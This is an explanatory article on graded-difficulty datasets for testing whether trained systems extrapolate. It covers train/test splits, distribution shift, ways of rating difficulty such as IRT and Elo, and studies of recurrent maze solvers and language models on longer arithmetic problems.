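# Graded-difficulty datasets: testing whether a learned system extrapolates beyond its training scenarios

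## What a graded test measures that an ordinary test does not

With a graded-difficulty dataset, a machine-learning system trains mostly on easier problems and is then tested on harder ones. There are usually two tests. The public test, whose items or scores developers can see while they work, goes somewhat beyond the training problems. The private test stays hidden until the final evaluation and goes furthest beyond them. Designers can also leave gaps in the range of training problems or include certain hard cases only rarely. The pattern of scores helps show whether the system learned the task or only the mix of problems it trained on.

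The difference matters when a system will meet conditions absent from its training. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that a model can do well on the loss (the error score that training reduces) and still act unsafely once its inputs shift. Researchers have no settled way to test for this. *GenBench* (2024), a workshop on generalisation in language processing, noted that many questions remained open about what generalising well means and how to evaluate it.

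### The ordinary split

In standard practice, developers divide their data into three sets, usually at random. An algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers on the training set are good. Developers use the validation set to make choices that the algorithm does not, such as the size of the model or when to stop training. At the end, they use the test set to estimate how the finished system will do on new data.

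Developers test a system on held-out examples because it may have overfitted its training examples. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that in medical prediction, a flexible predictor can learn rules that fit the training examples tightly but fail on new people, so its training error can be far too optimistic. Held-out examples correct for this. But when developers pick the training and test sets uniformly from one sample, both sets have the same distribution. A good score on such a test therefore gives no direct evidence of how the system would cope with dataset shift (also called distribution shift), which is a difference between the distribution behind the training data and the one behind the data the system later receives.

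An invented example shows how much an ordinary test can miss. A simulated vehicle has to reach the end of a road within a time limit without hitting any of one to eight moving obstacles. Its developers generate 100,000 scenarios with one to four obstacles, only 1% of which have four, and set aside 10,000 at random as a test. About 100 of the test scenarios have four obstacles, and none has more. The vehicle's controller tracks only the three nearest obstacles. For simplicity, the example assumes that it always succeeds with up to three obstacles and always crashes with more. It would score about 99% on the random test, but only three in eight, or 37.5%, on scenarios spread evenly over one to eight obstacles.

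A controller that had memorised one manoeuvre for each training scenario would fail a random test, because the test uses new starting positions. Such a controller has overfitted to the sample. The three-obstacle controller has instead overfitted to the distribution, so it looks excellent on a random split, which is drawn from that same distribution.

A short identity keeps the two apart. Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution of scenarios that the developers care about. Write $\hat{E}_{\text{train}}$ for the error on the training examples themselves, and $E_P$ and $E_Q$ for the expected error on new scenarios from P and Q. Then

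$$E_Q - \hat{E}_{\text{train}} = (E_P - \hat{E}_{\text{train}}) + (E_Q - E_P)$$

The first bracket is overfitting to the sample, which an ordinary test estimates. The second is the loss from the shift. For the three-obstacle controller, the errors are about 1% in training, 1% on the random test and 62.5% over the whole task, so the first bracket is roughly zero and the second is 61.5 points. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) measures the second bracket the same way. It compares a model's performance on the target data with its performance on a held-out part of the training distribution, so that overfitting to the training examples isn't counted as loss from the shift. A graded test therefore still needs an ordinary held-out set as a baseline.

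A bad test score is hard to interpret on its own. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) proposes a statistical test and lists three possible causes of a bad score: an unlucky draw of test examples, a predictor that does not generalise, or test data from a different distribution than the training data. Ordinary practice is to assume that the distributions are the same, but a graded test deliberately makes them different.

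An ordinary test seems to be enough when developers can already sample the conditions of use and those conditions change slowly. *train test split* (2025), a practitioner's blog post, argues that a test set can be an excellent predictor of performance on new data when developers build it to mirror the conditions of use. It adds that many teams outside academia keep refreshing their test sets with new data and move the old test data into training. The post limits its claim to modest shifts, which seems right. An ordinary test would not be enough for a vehicle that will one day meet eight obstacles when nobody has recorded more than four.

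### The case for a distant test

*The true test dataset for a generalised task*, a post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that the three-way split works very well when the task is to process data similar to the training data in a similar way. Its example of a more general task is describing how a program would run, given its code. If the training and validation sets contain only Python, a random test set, also in Python, cannot distinguish a system that learned the general task from one that learned to describe a narrow subset of Python programs. The post therefore recommends drawing the test set from somewhere very different, such as Java, and as far as possible from the training and validation data "while still in-distribution for the task".

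The programmer decides what counts as part of the task. If the task is to describe only Python programs, the distant test should use Python programs that are written in an unfamiliar style and do unfamiliar things, rather than programs in Java.

The force of the argument is easiest to see in probabilities. Suppose a system has learned either the rule of the task or a shortcut that works on the training distribution. On a random test both would pass, say with probability 0.95, so a pass leaves the odds between them where they were. On a distant test the rule might pass with probability 0.8 and the shortcut with 0.05. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by sixteen. (These numbers are invented too.)

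A failure is much less informative. A system trained only on Python has had no chance to learn Java's syntax, so it might fail on Java for that reason alone, even if it understands how programs run. Grading the test partly fixes this. If the rules stay the same and only a quantity changes, such as the number of obstacles, then training has already covered the rules the system needs. Testing it at values progressively further from those in training shows where its performance breaks down, whereas a single distant test gives only a pass or a fail.

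Work on language data gives this argument some empirical support. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) found that random splits, and the standard splits that come with datasets, give overly optimistic estimates of performance. They also tested deliberately biased splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Even the worst-case splits often underestimated the error on newly collected samples from the same domain, so a harsh split of existing data may still overstate how well a system performs. They recommend using several independent test sets, or several biased splits where that is not feasible. Designers with a simulator can generate new scenarios instead of re-splitting old ones, though a simulator has blind spots of its own.

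The LessWrong post says the distant test should be used only once, or close to it. If developers repeatedly tune against it, it becomes another validation set, and the system overfits to the new distribution instead of the old one. The post suggests keeping several distant sets in reserve. A similar problem arose with VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images in which the common answers differ between training and test. According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, most published methods relied on knowing how the split was built. They often inverted the training answers, answering mostly "yes" where "no" had been common. Researchers also used the test set to choose between models. A high score on VQA-CP could therefore reflect little more than knowledge of how the test was built.

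Choosing between models is difficult, and banning it does not remove the difficulty. The three-obstacle controller would score 99% on a validation set from the training distribution, so developers would have no reason to look for a better one. The LessWrong post credits Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz with the point that model selection is non-trivial once the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Their DomainBed (2020) formalised testing on a domain left out of training. The post itself proposes validating on slightly more than the training domains, for example by training on Python and C++, validating on those two and Lisp, and testing on Java. A public test in a graded dataset can serve the same purpose as the Lisp programs.

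A test item's distance from the training data depends on which system is being tested, so it can also disappear when the test stays the same. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, discusses the well-known problem of telling wolves from huskies when every training picture of a wolf has snow in it. A classifier can learn to rely on the pale background. A large image model could probably solve the benchmark anyway, because it has seen enough wolves and dogs elsewhere, but in Armstrong's view that amounts to adding training data until the benchmark is in-distribution. The same test items then measure something different for that model.

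### The scenario space and what training leaves out

All this assumes that the task has a boundary. The forum comment *Do we have good reason to think this particular deficit is unable to be remedied?* points out that, in set theory, a set has a complement only relative to some larger set. "Outside the training distribution" could mean a slightly wider neighbourhood of the training data or the whole of human cognition. A designer must therefore first define the scenario space, the set of all scenarios that count as instances of the task. In the vehicle example, the scenario space is every combination of one to eight obstacles and a road friction from 0.2 (roughly packed snow) to 0.9 (dry asphalt), with any starting positions and speeds for the obstacles.

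Inside that space the designer marks out three regions, each containing the one before:

$$S_{\text{train}} \subset S_{\text{public}} \subset S_{\text{private}}$$

The regions are nested, so the private test includes scenarios with two obstacles, as training does. However, the two sets share no individual scenarios or close copies.

One reason to include easy scenarios in a private test is that a new test set can differ from the old data in unintended ways. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports on a new test set designed to match the original CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, as closely as possible. Accuracy still differed by a significant amount, which the paper attributes to a small distribution shift. A graded test can detect such a shift with a control slice, a set of new private scenarios matched to a region that training or the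 public test already covers. If the score falls there too, something other than the added difficulty is affecting it. Easy scenarios also make it harder to exploit knowledge of the test's design. If every private scenario were a crowded road, a controller could raise its score by driving very slowly everywhere, but on an open road it would exceed the time limit.

A designer can keep scenarios out of training in three ways.

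- *Beyond the edge.* Training stops at some value of a parameter and the test continues past it.
- *A hole.* Training covers both sides of a region and contains nothing from inside it.
- *A rare region.* Training does include the region, but with far fewer scenarios than its share of the task.

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post by a former neural network researcher, illustrates the first two with forks. If a network is trained on forks with three to five tines, a test on two or six tines lies beyond the edge. If it is trained only on three and five, a test on four lies in a hole. The post argues that dividing examples into in-distribution and out-of-distribution is too coarse, because how far out an example lies, and in which direction, is crucial to whether a system generalises. It adds that people might wonder whether something with six tines is a fork. That question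 comes up more for tests beyond the edge than for tests in holes, which is another reason to define the scenario space beforehand.

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) gives a recipe for holding extreme values out of training on tabular data. A simple statistical model picks the two most influential numerical features, and any row in the lowest or highest 2.5% of either one is treated as out-of-distribution and kept out of training. If the features are independent, this affects 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of rows. The recipe first moves about 11.4% of all the data into the test set at random, then adds the remaining tail rows, which brings the test set to about 20% of the data. Nearly half of the test rows are then out-of-distribution, so a single average over the test set would blend two quite different results. The recipe also selects rows for unusual values,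 which are not necessarily harder to predict.

The choice of where to split the data needs to be justified because, as *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) notes, the split determines which forms of generalisation an evaluation measures. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, describes "data set splits for extrapolation" that divide data into structurally different parts, by meaning or by statistical properties, and it requires assessors to justify the criterion. This requirement is written for tests of detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs, but it applies equally well to graded tests.

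A system interpolates when it performs correctly in a hole, where training skipped the parameter values but every parameter lies between the lowest and highest values seen in training. It extrapolates when it performs correctly beyond the edge, where at least one parameter lies outside its training range. Strictly speaking, a rare region tests neither, because training does reach it. The nesting does not show which regions are rare, because a region belongs to $S_{\text{train}}$ whether training samples it a thousand times or a million.

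### Layout of the invented vehicle dataset

The training set covers one to four obstacles. Scenarios with four obstacles make up 1% of its samples, compared with 12.5% if samples were spread evenly over one to eight. It also excludes all roads with friction between 0.4 and 0.5. The public test covers one to six obstacles and includes that friction range. The private test covers one to eight obstacles and includes scenarios with two obstacles at friction 0.7 to 0.8, which the training set and the public test both exclude. With all obstacle counts and friction values weighted equally, the training set covers 41% of the scenario space, the public test 73% and the private test all of it.

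| Region | Training | Public test | Private test | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 obstacles, outside both holes | 99% of samples | yes | yes | Overfitting to the training sample; control slice in the private test |
| 4 obstacles, friction outside 0.4–0.5 | 1% of samples | yes | yes | Learning from a rare region |
| 1–4 obstacles, friction 0.4–0.5 | none | yes | yes | Interpolation across a hole that developers can see in the public test |
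| 5–6 obstacles, any friction | none | yes | yes | Extrapolation by one or two obstacles |
| 2 obstacles, friction 0.7–0.8 | none | none | yes | Interpolation into a hole that developers could not tune for |
| 7–8 obstacles, any friction | none | none | yes | Extrapolation past everything the public test covers |

The holes are easy tests. At 15 metres per second, a vehicle needs about 29 metres to stop at friction 0.4 and about 23 metres at 0.5, and any system that responds smoothly to friction will produce a reasonable value in between. The second hole is even easier because training data surrounds it. Passing it therefore proves little, but failing it would be alarming, especially if the system had easily passed the public hole, because that would suggest that developers had fixed only the public hole.

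Scores at the upper edge of the training range need more careful interpretation because training rarely includes four obstacles. A system that fails at five may in effect be two steps beyond what it learned properly, so its score at four has to be checked first. Five or six obstacles at friction 0.45 combine an unfamiliar count with a friction that training left out, so a designer who wants to measure extrapolation in the number of obstacles alone would score those cases separately.

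Friction also changes how hard it is to avoid the same number of obstacles. At 15 metres per second, the vehicle needs about 13 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 57 on packed snow. With eight obstacles on snow, some scenarios may have no safe path, so no controller could pass them, however it was trained.

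## Measuring how hard a scenario is

The vehicle dataset treats eight obstacles as harder than four, but four on packed snow may be harder to avoid than six on dry asphalt. A difficulty ladder is a sequence of separately scored test slices that run from easy to hard, so it depends on getting such orderings right. Designers can base the order on the scenario generator's settings, human judgement, ratings that settle as people attempt the problems, or a statistical model fitted to many solvers' answers.

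### Generator parameters

*Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) introduces two collections in which a single number sets the difficulty.

In the prefix sums collection, a program generates a string of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It then computes the running total after each bit and records 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. The input 1, 0, 1, 1 has running totals of 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the correct output is 1, 1, 0, 1. The collection has 10,000 strings of each length from 16 to 64 bits, and 10,000 each of 72, 128, 256 and 512 bits. Longer strings count as harder because a standard algorithm needs more work to solve them, although the rule is the same for every length.

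For the mazes, the program starts with a square grid of points and runs a randomised depth-first search. The search moves from each point to an unvisited neighbour and backs up when it gets stuck. The links it used form a spanning tree, a network that reaches every point and contains no loops. Those links become corridors, and the unused ones become walls. A tree has exactly one path between any two points, so the maze has one solution wherever the program places the start and the end. The published examples range from 9×9 to 21×21 cells.

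The program picks the start and end at random, so they can be neighbours even in a huge maze. Larger mazes are therefore harder only on average. Solution length would be a finer measure of difficulty, and the program could record it for each maze.

### Human judgement and ratings from play

Most exam questions and programming tasks have no such setting, so people have to rate their difficulty. Common labels are the school grade a question belongs to, an expert's rating of easy, medium or hard, and the number of steps in a worked solution. SWE-bench Verified groups its 500 software repair tasks by how long a person would need, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. Labels like these exist before any AI model has attempted the task, but they are coarse and often based on the opinions of a few people.

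Ratings from play draw on far more people. The chess site Lichess uses a chess engine to search 200 million games for positions with a single best next move, and turns those positions into puzzles. Each puzzle starts with a provisional Elo rating, chess's measure of playing strength. Its rating rises when a player fails to solve it and falls when a player succeeds, by amounts that depend on the player's own rating. The rating settles after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Schwarzschild and colleagues used these ratings to order a third collection, made up of chess puzzles, by difficulty.

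In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) gave numerical difficulty ratings to the problems in six datasets. For Lichess puzzles and for problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, they treated each attempt as a game between the person and the problem. They scored these games with Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo that accounts for players improving and attaches an uncertainty to every rating. The uncertainty can be large. One example puzzle has a difficulty of 0.299 ± 0.031 and another 0.418 ± 0.194, so the second could plausibly be easier, and a designer would be unwise to separate difficulty levels at a point between these ratings.

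### Item response theory

For their other four datasets, which cover competition mathematics, school mathematics, science questions and common sense, Ding and colleagues used item response theory (IRT). This method comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of every solver and the difficulty of every item together, from records of who answered what correctly. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

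$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here θ is the solver's ability and β is the item's difficulty, both measured in logits. When the two are equal, the solver succeeds half the time. A solver with θ = 1 succeeds with probability 0.73 on an item at β = 0 and 0.12 on one at β = 3. Each extra logit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7, so three logits divide them by about 20. Elo ratings follow the same curve in different units, where every 400 points changes the odds by a factor of ten.

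The values of θ and β are not known in advance, so a fitting program adjusts them all until the probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible. Only the difference θ − β affects the probabilities, so the analyst has to choose the scale's zero point, for example by setting the average difficulty to zero.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compare the Rasch model with two richer versions. The first adds a discrimination parameter *a*, which sets how sharply an item separates strong solvers from weak ones. The second also adds a guessing parameter *c*:

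$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-\beta)}}$$

On a question with four options, *c* might be 0.25. With *a* = 1, the solver who had a 0.12 chance at β = 3 now has a 0.34 chance.

Ranking items by failure rate is simpler, but can give the wrong order when different solvers attempt different items. Suppose strong solvers (θ = 3) attempt an item at β = 3 and succeed half the time, while weak solvers (θ = 0) attempt one at β = 1 and succeed 27% of the time. The second item has the higher failure rate even though it is easier. The Rasch model can recover the right order if the two groups also attempt some of the same items.

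Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a difficulty measure should reflect how capable the failing models are, as well as how many fail. *RIDE* (2025) gives an example of two questions with the same accuracy of 37.14% but fitted difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778, because four strong models solved only the first. When the same models attempt every question, the plain Rasch model's difficulty estimate depends only on how many models answer a question correctly, so it ranks questions exactly as failure rates do. In that case, separating these two questions requires something more, such as a discrimination parameter.

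Even then, the Rasch model improves on failure rates because it estimates how far apart items are in difficulty and lets designers add new ones. To add an item, Sun and colleagues hold the tested models' abilities fixed, run those models on the item and find the difficulty β that best fits the results.

They also used the scale to look for difficulties that tests fail to cover. In the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, the largest gap between neighbouring difficulties takes up 18% of the whole range, and the five largest take up half of it. A model could improve a lot inside such a gap without raising its score. Sun and colleagues prove that if an improvement is no wider than the largest gap, no number of repeated runs can guarantee detecting it. Eight of the 25 benchmarks they studied had a gap of at least a tenth of the range. (These are gaps in the test, unlike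 the holes described earlier, which are gaps in training.)

### Ratings from thousands of language models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied the Rasch model on a large scale in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They treated language models as students, using existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of how the models answered standard test questions.

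| Dataset | Content | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 756 | 4,433 |

They fitted each dataset separately, so a difficulty of 1 in ARC does not mean the same as a difficulty of 1 in MATH. Then they sorted each dataset's questions into ten equal bins for experiments on training with easy or hard questions. As a check, they tested models from the Qwen3 family, which had not been used in the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest.

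Human measures mostly gave a different order. Kordi and colleagues compared the two orders with a rank correlation, which is 1 when they agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. Neither measure was reliable on other datasets. The number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 in MATH, and answer length had −0.28 in MMLU-Pro and −0.13 in MuSR. In ARC, school grade, expert ratings and the other measures all had weak positive correlations.

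Some of these measures are poor stand-ins for human difficulty, since a long answer can be easy to write. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used a better measure, the results of real students. They fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models and compared the difficulties it estimated with those from student trials. The correlations were only 0.13 for a US medical licensing exam, about 0.3 for two tests of reading and writing, and 0.39 for school mathematics. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were each answered correctly by over 90% of the models. Part of the disagreement is a ceiling effect, because when nearly every model gets a question right, the answers contain little information about its difficulty.

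Human time predicts difficulty better on software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records how long people take to complete tasks in its test suite. *BRIDGE* (2026) treats fitted difficulty as a linear function of the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that human time predicts difficulty strongly across METR's suite but only weakly for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Perhaps human measures can separate very easy tasks from very hard ones but cannot rank tasks of similar difficulty. That would also help explain the low correlations within a single exam.

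### A ladder of generated problems

*nocot-bench* (Nanda, 2026) combines generated problems with a Rasch scale to measure how much reasoning a language model can do without writing out intermediate steps. It has 76 rungs of difficulty in 19 domains, including sudoku, arithmetic and shortest paths. Each rung has a fitted difficulty and a minimum success rate to account for lucky guesses. On the published scale, ten extra points double a model's odds of solving a problem at any rung, before the allowance for guessing.

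*The NCRI domains*, the benchmark's catalogue, lists what the generator varied and the resulting difficulty. In the chain task, the model applies a list of conditional steps to a starting number. In the arithmetic task, it evaluates one long expression with nested brackets.

| Task | Generator setting | Fitted difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2–3 steps | +0.34 |
| Chain | 6–8 steps | +4.83 |
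| Chain | 12 steps | +5.33 |
| Arithmetic | 1–2 operations | −3.32 |
| Arithmetic | 8–12 operations | +3.68 |
| Arithmetic | 16 operations | +2.84 |
| Arithmetic | 26 operations | +3.21 |

The chain task's difficulty levels are in the expected order but very unevenly spaced. Going from two or three steps to between six and eight divides a model's odds of success by about 90, while going from there to 12 divides them by only about 1.6.

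In the arithmetic task, difficulty does not even rise consistently with length, since expressions with 16 or 26 operations came out easier than those with 8 to 12. One possible reason is that long expressions can contain shortcuts. In the published example with 16 operations, one bracket rounds down to zero, so the product containing it is also zero. Noise may also contribute, because these rungs have only 12 to 20 items each. Only the 35 strongest models attempted the two longest rungs, so the difficulty estimates for those rungs depend on how well the Rasch model adjusts for the models' strength.

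### Difficulty predicted from driving logs

Recorded traffic has no generator setting, and simulating every scene with every new driving system would take a lot of computation. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo trained a network to predict difficulty instead. They replayed short recordings from the company's self-driving cars in simulation and let several planners (the software that chooses the car's path) take over the recorded car. A recording counted as a failure if the planner caused a collision or near-miss.

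The network learned to predict failure from the recording alone, using 5,600 failures and 80,000 successes. Because failures were so rare, the team had discarded the vast majority of successes, which means the network's scores are not probabilities of a crash. The team used the scores mainly to sort recordings into ten groups of equal size.

The scores were also useful for training a different kind of planner, which had not been used to create the labels. Training it on a tenth of the data, weighted towards difficult recordings, reduced its collisions by 15% compared with training on all the data. Many of the same situations therefore seem to be hard for both kinds of planner. However, the network learns to give low scores to the kinds of scene that the original planners handled well, even if a new planner would crash in them.

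### Where fitted scales go wrong

A fitted difficulty always depends on which solvers' results were used to fit it. If difficulty levels were based on medical students' results, the hardest levels would include many questions that almost all of Li and colleagues' models can answer.

A single difficulty scale can also combine several skills. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) notes that well-known applications of IRT to language benchmarks assume one ability per model, so they cannot detect such a mixture. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one ability may be enough for language models, because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. A single ability is less plausible for a vehicle controller. If a controller failed only on slippery roads, its failures would seem random on a difficulty scale that combined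 friction with the number of obstacles.

Even for language models, a change that should not affect the task can change which items are hardest. Dhar and colleagues used the answers of 102 models to fit a separate difficulty scale for each of 11 languages, with the same mathematics questions in every language. The rank correlation between two languages' difficulties averaged only about 0.5, ranging from 0.19 for French and Telugu to 0.72 for German and Russian. Estimates within each language were stable, so noise does not explain the disagreement. One remedy is to replace the single difficulty number with several ratings. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each item on 18 separate demands.

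A scale can also become outdated. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,055 programming problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated the abilities of 66 models from the easy and medium problems alone. On the hard problems, models released after September 2024 did better than their estimated ability predicted, by about 0.40 logits, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. This shift is modest. Judging by overall success rates, hard problems were about 1.3 logits harder than medium ones, so the gap narrowed but hard problems remained harder. On METR's tasks, a single Rasch scale with rising ability explained most of the apparent shift towards harder tasks.

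Refitting the scale whenever new models appear makes old and new scores incomparable. When Nanda refitted *nocot-bench* with harder rungs in September 2026, every difficulty changed and some models changed rank. Between such releases, the difficulties stay fixed and new models are only placed on the existing scale.

### When a generator parameter is safer

The most serious weakness of fitted difficulty for a graded test is its circularity. If "hard" means that models tend to fail, scores will fall as difficulty rises, whether or not any test scenario lies outside the training distribution. Meng and colleagues raise the same objection to using fitted difficulty to measure progress, and chose their programming problems because people had labelled their difficulty before any model attempted them. A generator parameter is also independent of the models, and it lets the designer exclude an exact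 range from training, such as every road with more than four obstacles.

Fitted scales also fail on the hardest items, where a private test needs them most. If no solver gets an item right, a higher β always fits the answers better, so the data give only a lower limit on its difficulty. Nanda tried to add 24 harder rungs to *nocot-bench* but had to drop 12 because fewer than two models scored clearly above the floor. A generator can still rank a 512-bit string as harder than a 256-bit one when every model fails both. It also computes the correct answers itself, whereas in a collection written by people, a question with a wrong answer key would look extremely hard because the best solvers would all "fail" it.

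The arithmetic difficulty levels show why the parameter still needs checking. A sensible compromise is to use the parameter to decide which scenarios to exclude from training, and solvers' results to check that difficulty rises with the parameter. For the vehicle, the designer would split the data by number of obstacles, then run several different controllers at each count while holding friction constant. If the controllers crashed less often with six obstacles than with five, the generator might be placing the sixth where it rarely gets in the way.

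## Training on easier cases and testing on harder ones

The simplest graded dataset uses a cut-off split, which excludes from training only the scenarios where one parameter is beyond a set value. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a parameter that makes scenarios harder and hold everything else about them constant. If longer problems also use rarer words, a drop in the score could come from either.
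2. Set a limit on the parameter before training begins and apply it to every stage of training. A language model whose last stage uses only short problems may have read thousands of long ones earlier.
3. Keep some scenarios from below the limit out of training, as the ordinary baseline test.
4. Generate new scenarios at several values above the limit, with the same number at each. These values are the rungs of the ladder. With 100 scenarios on a rung, a score of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. With 10,000, it is half a point.
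5. Report a separate score for every rung, starting below the limit.

### From small mazes to large ones

An ordinary feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it does the same number of processing steps on a small maze as on a large one. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, studied recurrent networks that repeat one block of four layers with the same weights each time. After training, the user can run more repetitions on a harder problem. Researchers came to call these "deep thinking" networks. For comparison, the team trained feed-forward networks of the same depth, in which every block had its own weights.

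The networks trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 cells, and an answer counted as correct only if it marked exactly the right path. On new 9×9 mazes, both recurrent and feed-forward networks scored above 97%. On 13×13 mazes, recurrent networks that had trained with 20 repetitions solved about half, and five extra repetitions at test time raised that to over 70%. Without extra repetitions, recurrence helped less. At a depth of 44 layers, for example, recurrent networks solved 30% of the 13×13 mazes and feed-forward networks solved 23%.

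The gap was wider on prefix sums. After training on 32-bit strings, recurrent networks with extra repetitions solved over 90% of longer ones. The best feed-forward network reached only 53% on 40-bit strings, even though the networks tested were up to 528 layers deep, so depth alone was not enough. On chess puzzles, with training limited to puzzles rated up to 1,385, extra repetitions helped only modestly. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledged that a puzzle's rating may be a poor guide to how much computation it needs, since a highly rated puzzle may just contain an unusual idea.

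These test problems were only a little harder than the training problems, and running the networks for too long ruined answers that had been correct. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, feeds the original problem back in at every repetition, so it is always available to the network. The second is a training method that runs the network for a random number of repetitions, then rewards it for improving on that partial result over a further random number. The network therefore cannot learn a behaviour that works only on a particular repetition, such as the fifth.

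With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit strings, while the earlier design solved none. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes and 74 of 100 mazes at 201×201. Of the 26 failures at the largest size, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. Exact-match scoring counts those answers the same as a completely wrong path, so a designer might report both the share of perfect answers and the number of errors per answer.

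One variant that Bansal and colleagues tried, which penalised the network for taking many repetitions, shows why a dataset needs several levels of difficulty. The network scored over 99% in training and 93.8% on 33×33 mazes, but solved no 59×59 mazes. A designer who had tested only at 33×33 would have concluded that it extrapolated well. The team also compared network widths by their accuracy on the 512-bit strings, so that test partly served as a validation set, and the 97% may be slightly too high.

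All these maze tests varied only the size. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) took Bansal's best maze network and varied two other properties as well. When only size varied, the network did even better than before, solving all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99 when given 3,000 repetitions. But when the starting cell could have more than one open neighbour, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and it stayed roughly the same on larger mazes. According to the dataset's description, the program places the start at random, but Knutson and colleagues report that every maze in the dataset starts at a dead end. The network had come to depend on this regularity, which tests that varied only size could not reveal.

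The other property was loops, which the training mazes lacked. Accuracy dropped sharply when the test mazes contained them, and extra repetitions did not help. The pattern of errors points to dead-end filling, a simple method that blocks off any cell with only one way out and repeats until only the route remains. A loop has no dead end, so the method leaves it open. On 143,000 mazes, with and without loops, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when the method gave a wrong answer. The match isn't complete because, unlike the network, dead-end filling can handle a start that has several open neighbours.

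The network had therefore learned to solve larger mazes, but only of one kind. Knutson and colleagues tried retraining it on 9×9 mazes in which each wall had a 1% chance of being opened, which puts a loop in about one maze in seven. Overall accuracy rose sharply, since most of the test mazes had loops, but the retrained networks were worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. *DART* (2026) keeps the recurrent architecture and changes the training, on the view that the main obstacle is the imbalance between the few valid solutions and the many invalid ones.

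### Language models on longer arithmetic problems

The second step of the procedure is the hard one for language models, because nobody can remove every difficult problem from a large part of the internet. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch on text they generated.

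The generator starts with a dependency graph, in which arrows show which quantities are needed to calculate others. It selects the graph's structure and an operation for each calculation (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division), fills in the starting numbers, and works out the rest. It then turns the graph into a story about animals in zoos, teachers in schools or films at a festival. In a very short problem, a zoo might have four lions and two more elephants than lions, and finding the total number of animals would take two additions. The story can leave some relations unstated, such as that the total is the lions plus the elephants. The number of operations sets the difficulty. The generator also discards exact duplicates, so no problem appears in both training and test.

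Because the generator has the whole graph, it can check the working as well as the answer. A second program converts the model's written solution back into a graph. The solution counts as correct only if the final answer is right and every step uses the right quantities and gets the right value, which rules out lucky guesses.

The models had 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny for a language model. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, they learned from problems with two to ten operations, totaling 10 billion tokens (pieces of words). Half of the problems had eight to ten operations. Zhang and colleagues then divided the test into three ranges by how often the model solved a problem at least once in 128 attempts, a measure called pass@128.

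| Operations | Position relative to pre-training | pass@128 after pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Inside | Close to 100% |
| 11–14 | Just beyond | Above zero |
| 15–20 | Far beyond | Close to zero |

Pass@128 is much easier to score well on than pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.98¹²⁸) of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If only pass@1 rises, the model may now be solving reliably what it used to solve occasionally, whereas a rise in pass@128 suggests that it can solve problems it almost never solved before.

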